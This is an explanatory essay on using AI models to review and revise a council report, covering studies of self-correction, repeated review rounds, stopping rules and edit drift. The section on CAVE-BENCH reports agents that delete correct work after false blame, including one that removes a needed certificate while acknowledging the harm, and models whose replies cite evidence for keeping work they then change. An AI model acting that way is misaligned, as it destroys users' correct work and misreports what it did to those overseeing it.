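The easiest reviewer to use is the model that wrote the draft. A council official can ask it to check the school report for mistakes, either in the conversation where it wrote the report or in a new one, and can ask for a second check after the first. These choices take almost no effort, but they change which errors the reviewer finds and how many false positives someone has to sort through.

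### A model checking its own text

A model that leaves an error in its own text may not know the right answer, or it may know the answer and not use it. To tell these apart, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same error in two places. In one version the error was in the user's message, as if a person had made it. In the other, Tsui put it into the model's own reply and let the model carry on writing. The 2,047 test cases ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Tsui then compared how often the model still reached the right answer:

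blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own reply / success rate with the error in the user's message).

For example, a model that recovers from 80 per cent of the errors in users' messages but only 28 per cent of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average blind spot across 14 models was 64.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

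All 14 models answer without first reasoning at length. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or even a negative one, meaning they did slightly better with errors in their own replies. Tsui attributes the difference to training examples, which for ordinary chat models almost never show a writer noticing and fixing a mistake. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, so the models evidently could already correct many of these errors.

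A newer test found a similar gap. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) left a false claim in the model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other runs, they also repeated the claim verbatim in a user's message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory. With the most effective label, the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim rose by a statistically significant amount in ten of 12 combinations of model and task, with increases of 23 to 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53.3 to 93.3 per cent. One reasoning model, gpt-oss-20B, already rejected the claim 76.7 per cent of the time and showed no significant increase.

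Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, which probably explains part of the increase. In a test on one model, brackets and tags without any role label produced some of the effect. The models' final answers didn't generally improve, because the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. That is fine for a maths problem, but a reviewer of the school report who works out the right growth rate without mentioning the error leaves the wrong figure of 12 per cent on page three.

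Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and their results for reasoning models suggest that newer ones may have a much smaller blind spot. But even an older model with no blind spot would have left most of its own errors uncorrected. When Tsui presented real model errors as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to correct, since a model can also overlook an error in someone else's text. But a shared error stays in the document whether the model overlooked it or lacked the knowledge to correct it. If the model has wrongly learned that the town grew by 12 per cent, it will probably accept the figure whoever seems to have written it.

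Better models may not escape this problem. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a more accurate DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer shallow slips, so a larger share of its remaining errors are deep ones that it can't detect. A comparison of so few models can't establish a general rule, but the result fits the earlier finding that more accurate models tend to choose the same wrong answers.

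### Starting a fresh session

In a fresh-session review, the reviewing model sees the document but not the conversation that produced it, including its own earlier arguments and decisions, so the draft is presented as someone else's work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all with Korean as their main language. Each document contained five planted errors, including one false fact, one contradiction and one omission. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed every document three times under each of four conditions.

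| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document, in a fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The document and the whole drafting conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The document and the original request, in a fresh session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The drafting conversation and the model's own first review of the document | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh-session review clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after adjustment for multiple comparisons), but it did not clearly beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). These results give a council that plans only one check little reason to expect much from opening a new conversation. If the council has already asked for one check in the drafting conversation, it should open a new conversation for the next check.

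These figures come from the updated version of the paper. The original version reported that fresh-session review beat all three alternatives, but Song later found that, in one run of the single same-session review, 92 per cent of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song couldn't confirm that these descriptions were unedited model output and excluded the run. All three comparisons would be significant if it were included. The remaining runs also gave conflicting results, with fresh-session review leading by 37.2 to 25.7 per cent in the first and trailing by 25.0 to 28.6 per cent in the second.

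Language complicates even the comparison that survived, because the fresh-session reviewer wrote in English and the same-session reviewer wrote in Korean. English may have helped the model reason, but the automatic matcher compared the English reports with a Korean list of errors and may have missed some correct findings. Song says the direction of the bias is uncertain.

The experiment may also understate how much a fresh session can help with a false premise. Song planted the errors in finished documents, so the drafting conversations presumably contained no arguments for them. If the school report's drafter had spent twenty messages justifying the 12 per cent figure, a reviewer in the same session would have read those arguments, while a reviewer in a fresh session would not. No experiment discussed here tests that case.

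Showing the reviewer the original request did not help, even with finding omissions. The reviewer caught 13 per cent of the planted omissions with the request and 19 per cent without it, but Song didn't test this difference for significance. A request to write a tutorial is also much vaguer than a list of required contents, so it would be rash to withhold such a list from a reviewer because of this result.

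Song's own paper is a small example of what fresh sessions miss. One fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the tables. A later session focused on the references found invented or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 entries, all of which two earlier rounds had missed. Song later checked every citation against its source and found more errors, including two percentages credited to Tsui that do not appear in Tsui's paper. The follow-up paper still gives several co-authors of one cited work different first names from those in the corrected reference list.

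Starting a new session had not been enough to expose the false names. The session that found them had a different task, and the last check used the sources. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) offers some broader evidence that a reviewer's task matters. Wu compared comments by ten AI reviewers on 20 computer architecture submissions with those of the human reviewers who had judged the same papers. The AI reviewers missed 111 concerns that the human reviewers had raised. According to the reviewing tool's own diagnosis, no chosen reviewer covered the relevant angle in 92 of these cases, and in the other 19 a suitable reviewer read the draft but didn't raise the concern. A council could therefore tell one reviewer to check only the figures and another to check only what the report leaves out.

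### What a second round adds

A follow-up paper, *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), used the same documents and errors to test whether a second fresh-session round helps. (The paper still quotes the older result, in which a fresh session significantly beat a single same-session review by 28.6 to 24.6 per cent.) The second reviewer saw the document alone, the document with questions from the first round, or the document with those questions and an author's answers. The answers came from another session of Claude Opus 4.6, which saw only the document and the questions.

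| Process | Real errors found, of 5 | False positives | Repeated findings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.297 | 0.529 | 0.376 |
| Two rounds, second with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.197 | 0.591 | 0.293 |
| Two rounds, second with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.204 | 0.607 | 0.303 |
| Two rounds, second with the document alone | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.168 | 0.620 | 0.263 |

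The counts are averages per document. Every two-round process found more real errors than a single round but had a lower F1. All the drops in F1 were clear, including the one for the question-and-answer process (p < 0.001). In a smaller pilot with ten documents, a third round lowered F1 further, to 0.216, and raised recall from 0.52 to 0.54.

Part of the drop comes from how Song counts repeated findings. They lower precision, so a second reviewer who finds the same real error as the first lowers the process's score. Without the repeats, the F1 calculated from the average counts is about 0.41 for one round, 0.37 for the question-and-answer process and 0.35 for the other two. One round still scores highest, but its lead over the process with a document-only second round shrinks by nearly half.

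How much should a second look have found? A single reviewer misses 47.1 per cent of the errors. If two looks missed errors independently, both would miss 0.471², or 22 per cent, and together they would find about 78 per cent. They actually found 62 per cent. The second look caught fewer than one in five of the errors that the first had missed, although a first look catches more than half of all the errors. In the terms of the last section, two looks by this model were worth about 1.3 independent ones, since 0.471 to the power 1.3 is about 0.38. The model largely repeated its misses. (Song ran this condition only once per document, so the figure is less certain than the others.)

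Whether the extra findings are worth having depends on consequences that F1 doesn't measure. Without the repeats, F1 is the number of real errors found divided by the sum of that number, half the false positives and half the misses. It therefore weights false positives and missed errors equally, which is an odd assumption for someone reviewing a public report.

The question-and-answer process found 3.03 − 2.64 = 0.39 more real errors per document than a single round, and reported 8.47 − 5.23 = 3.24 more false positives. If a missed error costs *M* and a false positive costs *F*, the second round pays when

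0.39 × *M* > 3.24 × *F*, or *M* > 8.3 × *F*.

So the round is worth running if missing an error is worse than dealing with about eight false alarms. The threshold rises to about ten if the second reviewer sees only the document, and to about 12 if it sees only the document and the questions. For the first round, it is about two. Suppose the planning officer needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm. The officer then spends about 83 minutes on false alarms for each additional real error found. That time is well spent if the error would have doubled the pupil forecast, but not if it is a misspelt street name. Repeated findings add a little more time, because somebody has to recognise them as repeats.

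Song concludes that the best number of rounds is exactly one. That follows only if a missed error costs less than these thresholds, and if all that the false alarms cost is time. (A reviser who acts on them can also damage correct text.)

### Invented findings and drift

Song attributes the extra false positives to pressure on the next reviewer, who is told to find more errors after the first round has caught the obvious ones, and so invents some. In one program, the first round found three real errors. The second produced seven new findings, one of which was real. The other six included speculative worries about speed, style suggestions and hypothetical cases.

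But pressure can't be the whole explanation. A second reviewer who saw only the document didn't know about the first round, yet it added 4.47 false positives, more than either of the reviewers who saw earlier questions. The first round had produced 5.23. A simpler explanation is that this model makes four or five false reports whenever someone asks it to find errors in one of these documents. Successive reviews find many of the same real errors but make different false reports, so the total number of real findings levels off while false positives keep accumulating.

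The process with questions and answers had its own problem, which Song calls *review target drift*. In the pilot, Song told the second reviewer to check the author's answers as well, and the reviewer began criticising the answers instead of the document. In one case, three of its four new findings were about the answers. New instructions to treat the answers as background reduced false positives from 11.4 to 10.5 per document.

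The answers may do more harm when the drafter and the reviewer share a false premise. If the reviewer asks where the 12 per cent comes from, the same model answers, and it may well defend the figure. A second reviewer would then see both the claim and what looks like independent confirmation of it. This would entrench the error, but we can't tell from Song's planted errors whether it happens.

Song recommends spending any extra money on parallel reviews. Three separate reviews, with a finding accepted only if at least two reviewers reported it, had an F1 of 0.393, slightly above the 0.376 for one review. The gain depends on how Song combined the reports, because adding a second reviewer who saw only the document was also a form of parallel review, and it had the worst F1 of all. That process pooled the two reviewers' findings and so kept all their false alarms, while the vote dropped those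 that only one reviewer reported. The vote also dropped any real error that only one reviewer found, and Song doesn't say how many were lost this way.

Adding reviewers with different priorities seems to help more. Wu's pool contains 200 reviewer descriptions, each with its own field and concerns. With four AI reviewers, the comments covered 72 per cent of the concerns that human reviewers raised, and nine comments per paper matched no human concern. With ten, those figures rose to 85 per cent and 29. The human reviewers raised about 34 concerns per paper, so the six extra AI reviewers matched between four and five more, and added four or five unmatched comments for each. That is roughly half of Song's rate, but Wu's standard is easier to meet because a partly related comment counts as a match. An unmatched comment may also describe a real flaw, since nobody knew all the errors in these papers.

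Song worked alone and used only one model, and the automatic matching makes the absolute figures hard to trust. The same model, reviewing the same documents in fresh sessions, had a recall of 27.1 per cent in the first paper and 52.9 per cent in the second. Song attributes the difference to a better matching method, but the reviewer also reported about twice as many findings per document in the second paper, which a change in matching method cannot explain.

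Nobody revised the documents between rounds either, so the second reviewer could spend its effort rediscovering errors that a real author would already have fixed, and it never saw errors that the fixes might have introduced. Song's planted errors also resemble slips, like those in the last section, so these experiments provide very little evidence about how a model treats a premise it accepts as true.

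### Why a rising score is a poor reason to stop

A council that revises its report after each round might ask the reviewer for a score out of ten and stop when the score is high enough. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar rule in a simulated conference, where AI reviewers judged 100 human-written papers and 100 AI-written ones on the same topics. Three reviewers and a chair, all the same model, scored each paper from 1 to 10. The conference accepted papers that averaged 6 or more, and a model revised the rest in response to the reviews and resubmitted them.

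In the first round, 78 of the AI-written papers passed. After one revision, the average score of the other 22 rose from 5.79 to 6.09, and by the third round every AI-written paper had been accepted. Yet none of them reported a real experiment. Running experiments would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues had the writing model predict the results. A reviewer that sees only the text can hardly discover that the results were predicted, so its score doesn't show whether the central claim is true.

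Of the issues that reviewers had raised about the 22 papers, human annotators set aside 56 that no rewriting could fix. The revisions improved 81 of the other 174, or 47 per cent. The review scores also had some relation to quality, since the same system matched the real conference's decisions on 73.7 per cent of 100 human submissions. But where the scores of AI-written and human-written papers differed most, the AI reviewers had preferred the AI papers, while human annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7 per cent of judgements and the AI paper in 33.3 per cent.

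Wording alone can raise a score. When Li and colleagues had a model polish 40 per cent of the text of human papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Selection probably helped too, because only papers that had scored below 6 went through revision. Some of those had presumably been unlucky and would have scored higher on a second reading even without changes. The researchers would have needed to resubmit some rejected papers unchanged to separate luck from improvement.

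Stopping at the first passing score makes luck even more important. Suppose a flawed report has a 40 per cent chance of scoring 6 or more in each round, and the revisions leave the flaw unchanged. Its chance of passing at least once in five rounds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent. An editor who sees only the last score would think the process had worked.

*MARGEN* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system with a stopping rule of this kind. A chain of models queries Amazon sales data and writes market reports for businesses. One model reviews each draft and scores its clarity and layout, and it sees its own earlier reviews and the writer's replies. The process ends when both scores reach a perfect 10, or after four rounds.

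First drafts scored about 7 for clarity and 8 for layout, and the scores rose from round to round. Koshkin and colleagues worried that the reviewer might be giving later drafts higher scores just because they were revisions, so they had a model compare pairs of versions without telling it which was later. It consistently preferred the later one. They also looked at the reports and thought the later ones were clearly better. This is good evidence that the reports became clearer and more attractive. But the stopping rule doesn't depend on whether the numbers are right, and a preliminary tool for verifying the data was separate from the reviews.

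The rule may even help entrench early errors. The first drafts tended to be too short, and the writing model was especially good at adding or expanding text when the reviewer's comments called for it. If an early query had returned the wrong sales figure, each round could have added analysis and recommendations based on that figure while the clarity score went up.

A harsh reviewer creates the opposite problem. Each of Wu's ten AI reviewers recommended acceptance or rejection on a scale from +2 to −2, and the average recommendation was negative for 19 of the 20 papers, including all but one of those that conferences had accepted. Requiring a positive average would have held back almost all of them. Accepted papers still averaged higher than rejected ones (−0.23 versus −0.43), so the scores can help someone compare two drafts, but they don't show when a draft is good enough.

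Counting serious complaints doesn't solve this. One of Wu's projects went through four submissions before a conference accepted it. The share of AI comments that described a major weakness fell only from 43 per cent for the first version to 39 per cent for the accepted one.

### Rules for stopping

The simplest rule is to fix the number of rounds in advance. *SEPAL* (2026), a study in which models revise their answers to test questions after comments from a critic model, supports a low number. The first exchange raised average accuracy from 72.59 to 75.91 per cent, and the next three together added only 0.40 points. The first exchange corrected 6.50 per cent of all answers and turned 3.19 per cent from right to wrong, or about five spoiled for every ten corrected. Over the next three, the corrected total rose by 1.29 points and the spoiled total by 0.89, or about seven spoiled for every ten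 corrected.

The best number of rounds depends on the task. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the gain in accuracy grew from 5.68 points after the first exchange to 6.91 after the fourth. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, it shrank from 4.02 to 3.33. *SEPAL* therefore recommends choosing a stopping rule on one set of examples and testing it on another. The council could do this by trying one, two and three rounds on old reports with planted errors. In Song's results, a two-round process had the best F1 for only five of the 30 documents. The first round had found unusually few errors in those five, which suggests that an extra round mainly helps when the first one goes badly.

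A second rule is to stop when another round is no longer worth running. After each round, someone checks the new findings and counts the real errors and the false alarms. Review continues as long as the number of real errors, multiplied by the harm of missing one, exceeds the number of false alarms, multiplied by the effort of dismissing one. This applies the calculation from Song's data to the council's own numbers. The rule needs a person, or at least a reliable check, to decide which findings are real. Because it can judge a round only after it has run, there is always one round that wasn't worth running before the process stops.

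Waiting until the reviewer reports nothing is a worse version of the same idea. A reviewer that makes four or five false reports per document may never return an empty list. If the instructions tell it to report only errors it is sure of, it may return an empty list early because it is sure the 12 per cent figure is correct.

Reviewers in two studies caught wrong information more often than omissions. If each round of review does the same, omissions will make up a growing share of the errors that remain. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers that other models might use for marking. They detected a planted wrong entry six to seven times as often as a planted gap. With the rate of false alarms on correct lists subtracted, they detected 30 per cent of the wrong entries and 9 per cent of the gaps, and the 9 per cent could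 have been chance. Song's fresh-session reviewers, who checked whole documents, caught 48 per cent of the false facts and 19 per cent of the omissions.

A more ambitious rule tries to estimate how many errors are left. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. With two reviewers, the equivalent is

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

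where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of real errors that each finds and *m* is the number that both find. If the second reviewer catches 80 per cent of what the first caught, the method assumes that it catches 80 per cent of everything.

This estimate can be far too low when reviewers miss the same errors, as Song's data show. In the process where the second reviewer saw only the document, the first review found 2.67 of the five errors, and the two together found 3.10. If the second review also found 2.67 on its own, the two had 2.24 in common, and the estimated total is 2.67² / 2.24, or 3.18. The council would conclude that less than a tenth of an error remained in each document, when the real number was 1.9. The formula in effect counts only the errors this model can detect. If both reviewers believe the 12 per cent figure, neither lists it, and the estimate is the same as if the figure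 were true.

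## Revising between rounds without adding errors

In Song's experiments, nobody revised the documents in response to the reviews, so a false positive wasted only the time it took to dismiss. A reviser who acts on a false positive can introduce a real error by changing a sentence that was right. Revisers can also damage passages that no comment mentioned. In *SEPAL*, the first exchange with a critic made about one correct answer wrong for every two wrong answers it corrected.

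Revising without comments may not help. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 revised its own answers to a set of questions, its accuracy fell from 84.2 to 83.1 per cent, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 96.8 to 96.4. These drops are not much larger than the variation between runs, but neither model improved.

### What long chains of edits do to a document

Editing damage is easiest to measure in a document that starts without errors. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, pairs every editing instruction with another that undoes it. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and a fresh session then merges the files back into one in date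 order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Ten round trips make a chain of 20 edits, and nobody corrects anything along the way.

A program scores the final document by comparing it with the original. It first splits both into parts, which for a recipe are the ingredients (40 per cent of the score), steps (40 per cent) and tips (20 per cent). Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but writing 800 g lowers it a lot.

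| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The best three models lost about 25 per cent of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50 per cent. Short trials predicted the final results poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20. When Laban and colleagues extended the chain to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell below 60, although the loss slowed.

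About 80 per cent of the loss behind these averages came from a few severe failures rather than steady wear. Laban and colleagues define a severe failure as a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the share is 86.3 per cent. Its average loss was 19.1 points, so severe failures accounted for about 16.5 points per run, or roughly 43 points for each of the 38.1 per cent of runs that had one. Most documents therefore came through nearly intact, while some lost almost half their content. If a council spot-checked three revisions and found them clean, the fourth could easily be badly damaged.

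Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, whereas the strongest ones mostly kept the content but introduced errors. Checking that every section of the school report is still there will catch little of the damage a strong model does.

These results may not fully apply to review, because the editing tasks require larger changes than most review comments do. Splitting a ledger affects every line, while correcting a growth rate affects only a few. In single round trips, GPT 5.2 scored lower on tasks that involved splitting, merging or classifying than on those that involved small changes to the text. In a real review process, the next reviewer may also catch the damage. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, describes the benchmark as a stress test and notes that working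 systems can add checks between steps.

The test may also overstate how well the models would do on a council report. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the instruction, which left less to undo. The documents were fairly short, mostly 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits on documents of 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9 on documents of 10,000. But models are improving quickly. The tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 are only 16 months apart, so newer models probably lose less than the ones in the table.

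The score measures faithfulness to the original rather than truth, so a model that keeps a false growth rate of 12 per cent unchanged through 20 edits receives full marks for that figure.

### Distortion through repeated rewriting

Some revisers rewrite the whole text in every round, each time starting from the previous version. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, studied this with three small models of seven to nine billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). In most of the experiments, the models translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times.

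One news item began with a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the story was about a bus that had received a $50,000 fine. After 100, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, followed by an explosion. The number 50,000 remained through all 100 rounds, but it no longer described the car's value. Someone who only checked that the figures in the first and last versions matched would have noticed only the change from pounds to dollars.

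Much of the distortion happened early. When two models shared the work and each round took the text through both French and Thai, only about 6 per cent of its claims still matched the original after ten rounds, and 4 per cent after 100. Using only French, which is closer to English than Thai is, did far less damage. Errors also accumulated when the models rephrased text, which is closer to what a reviser does. When Mohamed and colleagues told the models to reword 30 news articles without changing their meaning, factual accuracy was still falling after 100 rounds.

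A lower *temperature* and a stricter prompt both slowed the distortion. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. With it almost at zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. This is expected, because once an almost deterministic model returns a text unchanged, it will keep returning the same text, including any errors from the first two rounds. The stricter prompt gave the model detailed instructions to preserve the original meaning entirely.

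Large current models would surely distort a text more slowly than these small ones. The decline may also look gradual partly because of averaging, since average scores in DELEGATE-52 fell smoothly even though individual documents had sudden failures.

### When the reviewer is wrong about correct text

A reviser who is careful with the text can still damage it by believing a false comment. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents (models that use files and other tools on their own) respond when someone wrongly blames their work for a problem. Its benchmark, CAVE-BENCH, contains 365 tasks. In every scored run, the agent's work is correct before the accusation. The workspace contains reasons and records that support the work, but the agent can't access the fact that would disprove the accusation. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask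 for the missing evidence.

In one task, an infrastructure manager blames an approved security certificate for a fault on a website and asks the agent to fix the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement certificate existed and that removing this one would cut off secure access to the site, but removed it anyway. Three other models with the same evidence kept the certificate and asked the provider to check. To measure the harm, a program replays 60 attempts to connect securely to the site, all of which succeed with the certificate in place and fail without it.

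| Model | Accepted the blame, at least in part | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.9% | 21.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| Hy3 | 17.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 29.2% | 37.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 44.3% | 52.2% |
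| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 58.3% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

All these runs used Claude Code, a program that gives a model its tools. The choice of program matters, since Grok 4.5's damage rate rose from 27.3 to 43.1 per cent when it ran in OpenCode instead.

A model's reply was a poor guide to what it did. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work more than three times as often as it accepted the blame. In 59 per cent of the runs where Claude Opus 5 damaged the work, it first cited the evidence supporting it. A reviser can therefore change a paragraph even after correctly explaining in the covering note why it should be kept.

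A false positive in a review is a milder version of such an accusation. It usually points to a particular sentence, and the reviser can often check the objection against the rest of the document. Comments of this kind probably cause damage less often than the rates in CAVE-BENCH would suggest. Those rates are more relevant to comments about outside facts. If a reviewer wrongly objects that the existing school can't have 60 empty places, a reviser who has only the report can't tell whether the objection is right.

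The source of the accusation also mattered. Agents accepted the blame and did damage in 39.7 per cent of runs where the accusation appeared in the project's own background files. Appeals to authority caused more harm than any other kind of pressure. So it may help to give the reviser comments without the reviewers' names and job titles, and to keep unconfirmed comments out of the standing instructions.

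Mao and colleagues compared tasks in which the agent inherited work with saved evidence and tasks in which it had just done and verified the work itself (fresh work). On fresh work, resistance based on evidence was 7.05 percentage points less common, and damage despite recognised evidence was 3.75 points more common, but average harm was 1.08 points lower. Seven of the ten stronger models did more harm on fresh work, while the four weaker ones damaged it 11 to 20 points less. The two groups also contained different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of saving evidence. It gives the council some reason to keep a note of where each figure came from, particularly if a strong model does the revising, but no reason to rely on that note to prevent damage.

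### Why the error count levels off

Suppose each round of review and revision fixes a fraction *f* of the errors that the reviewers are able to see, and adds *g* new ones. Then

next = (1 − *f*) × current + *g*.

If a draft starts with ten visible errors, *f* = 0.5 and *g* = 1, the first round leaves 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6 visible errors. The table also includes five shared errors that no reviewer can see.

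| Rounds | Visible errors | Shared errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Limit | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The rates in this example are illustrative but plausible. Song's reviewer found about half of the planted errors in one round and made about five false reports per document. If a reviser fixed every real error the reviewer found, *f* would be about 0.5. If the reviser also damaged correct text in response to one false report in five, *g* would be about 1.

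The count stops falling when a round adds as many errors as it fixes, which happens at *g*/*f*, or two errors here. A better reviewer raises *f*, but even a perfect one (*f* = 1) leaves *g* errors, because nobody has reviewed the latest revision. Only more careful revision can reduce *g*. A good draft can also get worse. At these rates, a report that starts with one visible error averages 1.5 after a round of review and revision.

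The shared errors stay at five only if the reviewers can see every new error. That is doubtful, because a reviser can drop a caveat, and models are bad at noticing omissions. If the reviewers can't see one new error in five, each round adds 0.2 shared errors that they can't remove. The total then falls to about 7.9 by the fifth round and slowly rises after that.

### Changing less and checking what changed

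The simplest way to reduce *g* is to stop the reviser from changing text that needs no correction. The council can ask for a replacement for each faulty passage in the school report, rather than a new version of the whole report, and have a program or an officer paste it in. Everything else then stays unchanged. *RLDE* (2026), which describes a system limited to small editing operations, reports that 12.4 per cent of the system's edits to language learners' texts were unnecessary, against 22.1 per cent for GPT-4. GPT-4 scored slightly higher for overall quality, however (4.6 against 4.4 out of 5), and it is now an old model.

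Giving a model editing tools doesn't guarantee small edits. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models simple tools for reading files, writing them and running code. All four scored lower than without tools, by about 6 points on average after 20 edits. The models wrote files out themselves more often than they changed them with code. Removing irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

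Local edits don't fully correct a false premise, because other statements depend on it. If the officer changes only the 12 per cent to 2, the pupil forecast, the number of classrooms and the budget will still be based on 12. The reviser should therefore list every statement that relies on the premise before changing any of them, and then edit each one. If the list is incomplete, the report will contradict itself, but the next reviewer may notice the contradiction.

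After each revision, a program should list every change from the previous version, and someone should match each change to an accepted comment. A change that matches no comment is suspect. The list also shows deletions, which a reviewer who sees only the new version will probably miss. It is short enough to read when the edits are local, but not when a full rewrite changes nearly every sentence. The last revision should be checked this way too, because no later review will catch the errors it adds.

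Asking a model whether two versions mean the same thing is a weaker check. Laban and colleagues compared GPT 5.4's similarity ratings with those of their specialised programs and found a rank correlation of 0.63. For pairs of similar length, which are harder to judge, the correlation was 0.47. Models tended to give high ratings to documents that looked similar but contained serious errors.

The reviser also needs a rule for deciding which comments to accept. Mao and colleagues told agents to present new evidence that someone could check independently before deleting or reversing verified work. Across two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9 to 13.2 per cent. Blocking such actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time reduced it to 11.9 per cent.

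However, every accusation in CAVE-BENCH is false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would never damage anything. The experiment therefore can't show how many true comments the rule would block, which is a serious gap when a draft rests on a false premise. A reviewer who writes that 12 per cent "seems high for a town this size" is right but has offered no evidence. If the reviser rejects the comment, the error stays. It is safer to leave the figure for now, mark it as disputed and send the question to someone who can look up the census.

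Finally, the council should keep the original draft, both to undo bad revisions and to use as the starting point for each new one. In the broken-telephone experiments, distortion accumulated because each round started from the previous round's output. A reviser can avoid this by applying the full list of accepted corrections to the original each time, so that the latest text is always one revision away from the original, however many rounds of review produced the list. None of these studies tested this method, and a long list may be harder to apply correctly. The original also contains the drafter's errors, so a revised passage that differs from it may well be an improvement.

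## What happens when AI reviewers inherit a false premise

Careful revision can't remove an error that no reviewer reports. If that error is a false premise, the document can get worse even when every comment is good, because the revisions add text that depends on the premise.

### Four sound comments on a wrong date

Suppose a law, invented for this example, requires every public building to have a certificate of step-free access from 1 April 2027. A council asks a model for a report on the law, and the draft wrongly gives the start date as 1 October 2027. The draft's timetable sets a deadline of the end of March for surveying the council's 12 buildings and the end of September for building work. Four reviewers read the report one after another, and a model revises it after each review.

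| Round | Comment | Revision | Statements that depend on 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | | | 2 |
| 1 | The council must invite bids for the work, which takes three months | Bids from April to June, work from July to September | 3 |
| 2 | Building work in schools would disrupt lessons | Schools in July and August, other buildings in September | 4 |
| 3 | The report should give costs by financial year | All building costs fall in the year from April 2027, and none in the year before | 6 |
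| 4 | An annex puts staff training in March, "the month before the law starts", which contradicts the main text | Training moves to September | 7 |

Each comment is sound on its own. The council does have to invite bids, builders do disrupt lessons, and a report shouldn't contradict itself. But on 1 April 2027 the council will have surveyed 12 buildings but will have no builders and no certificates.

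None of the first three comments claims that the law starts in October. The second, for example, amounts to "if the law starts in October, do the schools in the summer holidays", which is good advice even though the condition is false. Someone who judged the comments one at a time would approve all of them.

The fourth round did the most damage. The drafting model had taken the training date in the annex from correct guidance, so that date was the only clue to the error. The reviewer correctly noticed a contradiction, but the reviser resolved it in favour of October, the date that six other statements depended on. Those statements are not evidence for October, because they all derive from the same wrong sentence.

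Correcting the date now takes more work than replacing one month with another. If the council moved the whole timetable six months earlier, the school work would fall in January and February, during term, and the costs would fall in a year with no budget for them. A model might also become less likely to accept the correct date as the text grows, but this example can't show that.

### Whether current models question a premise unprompted

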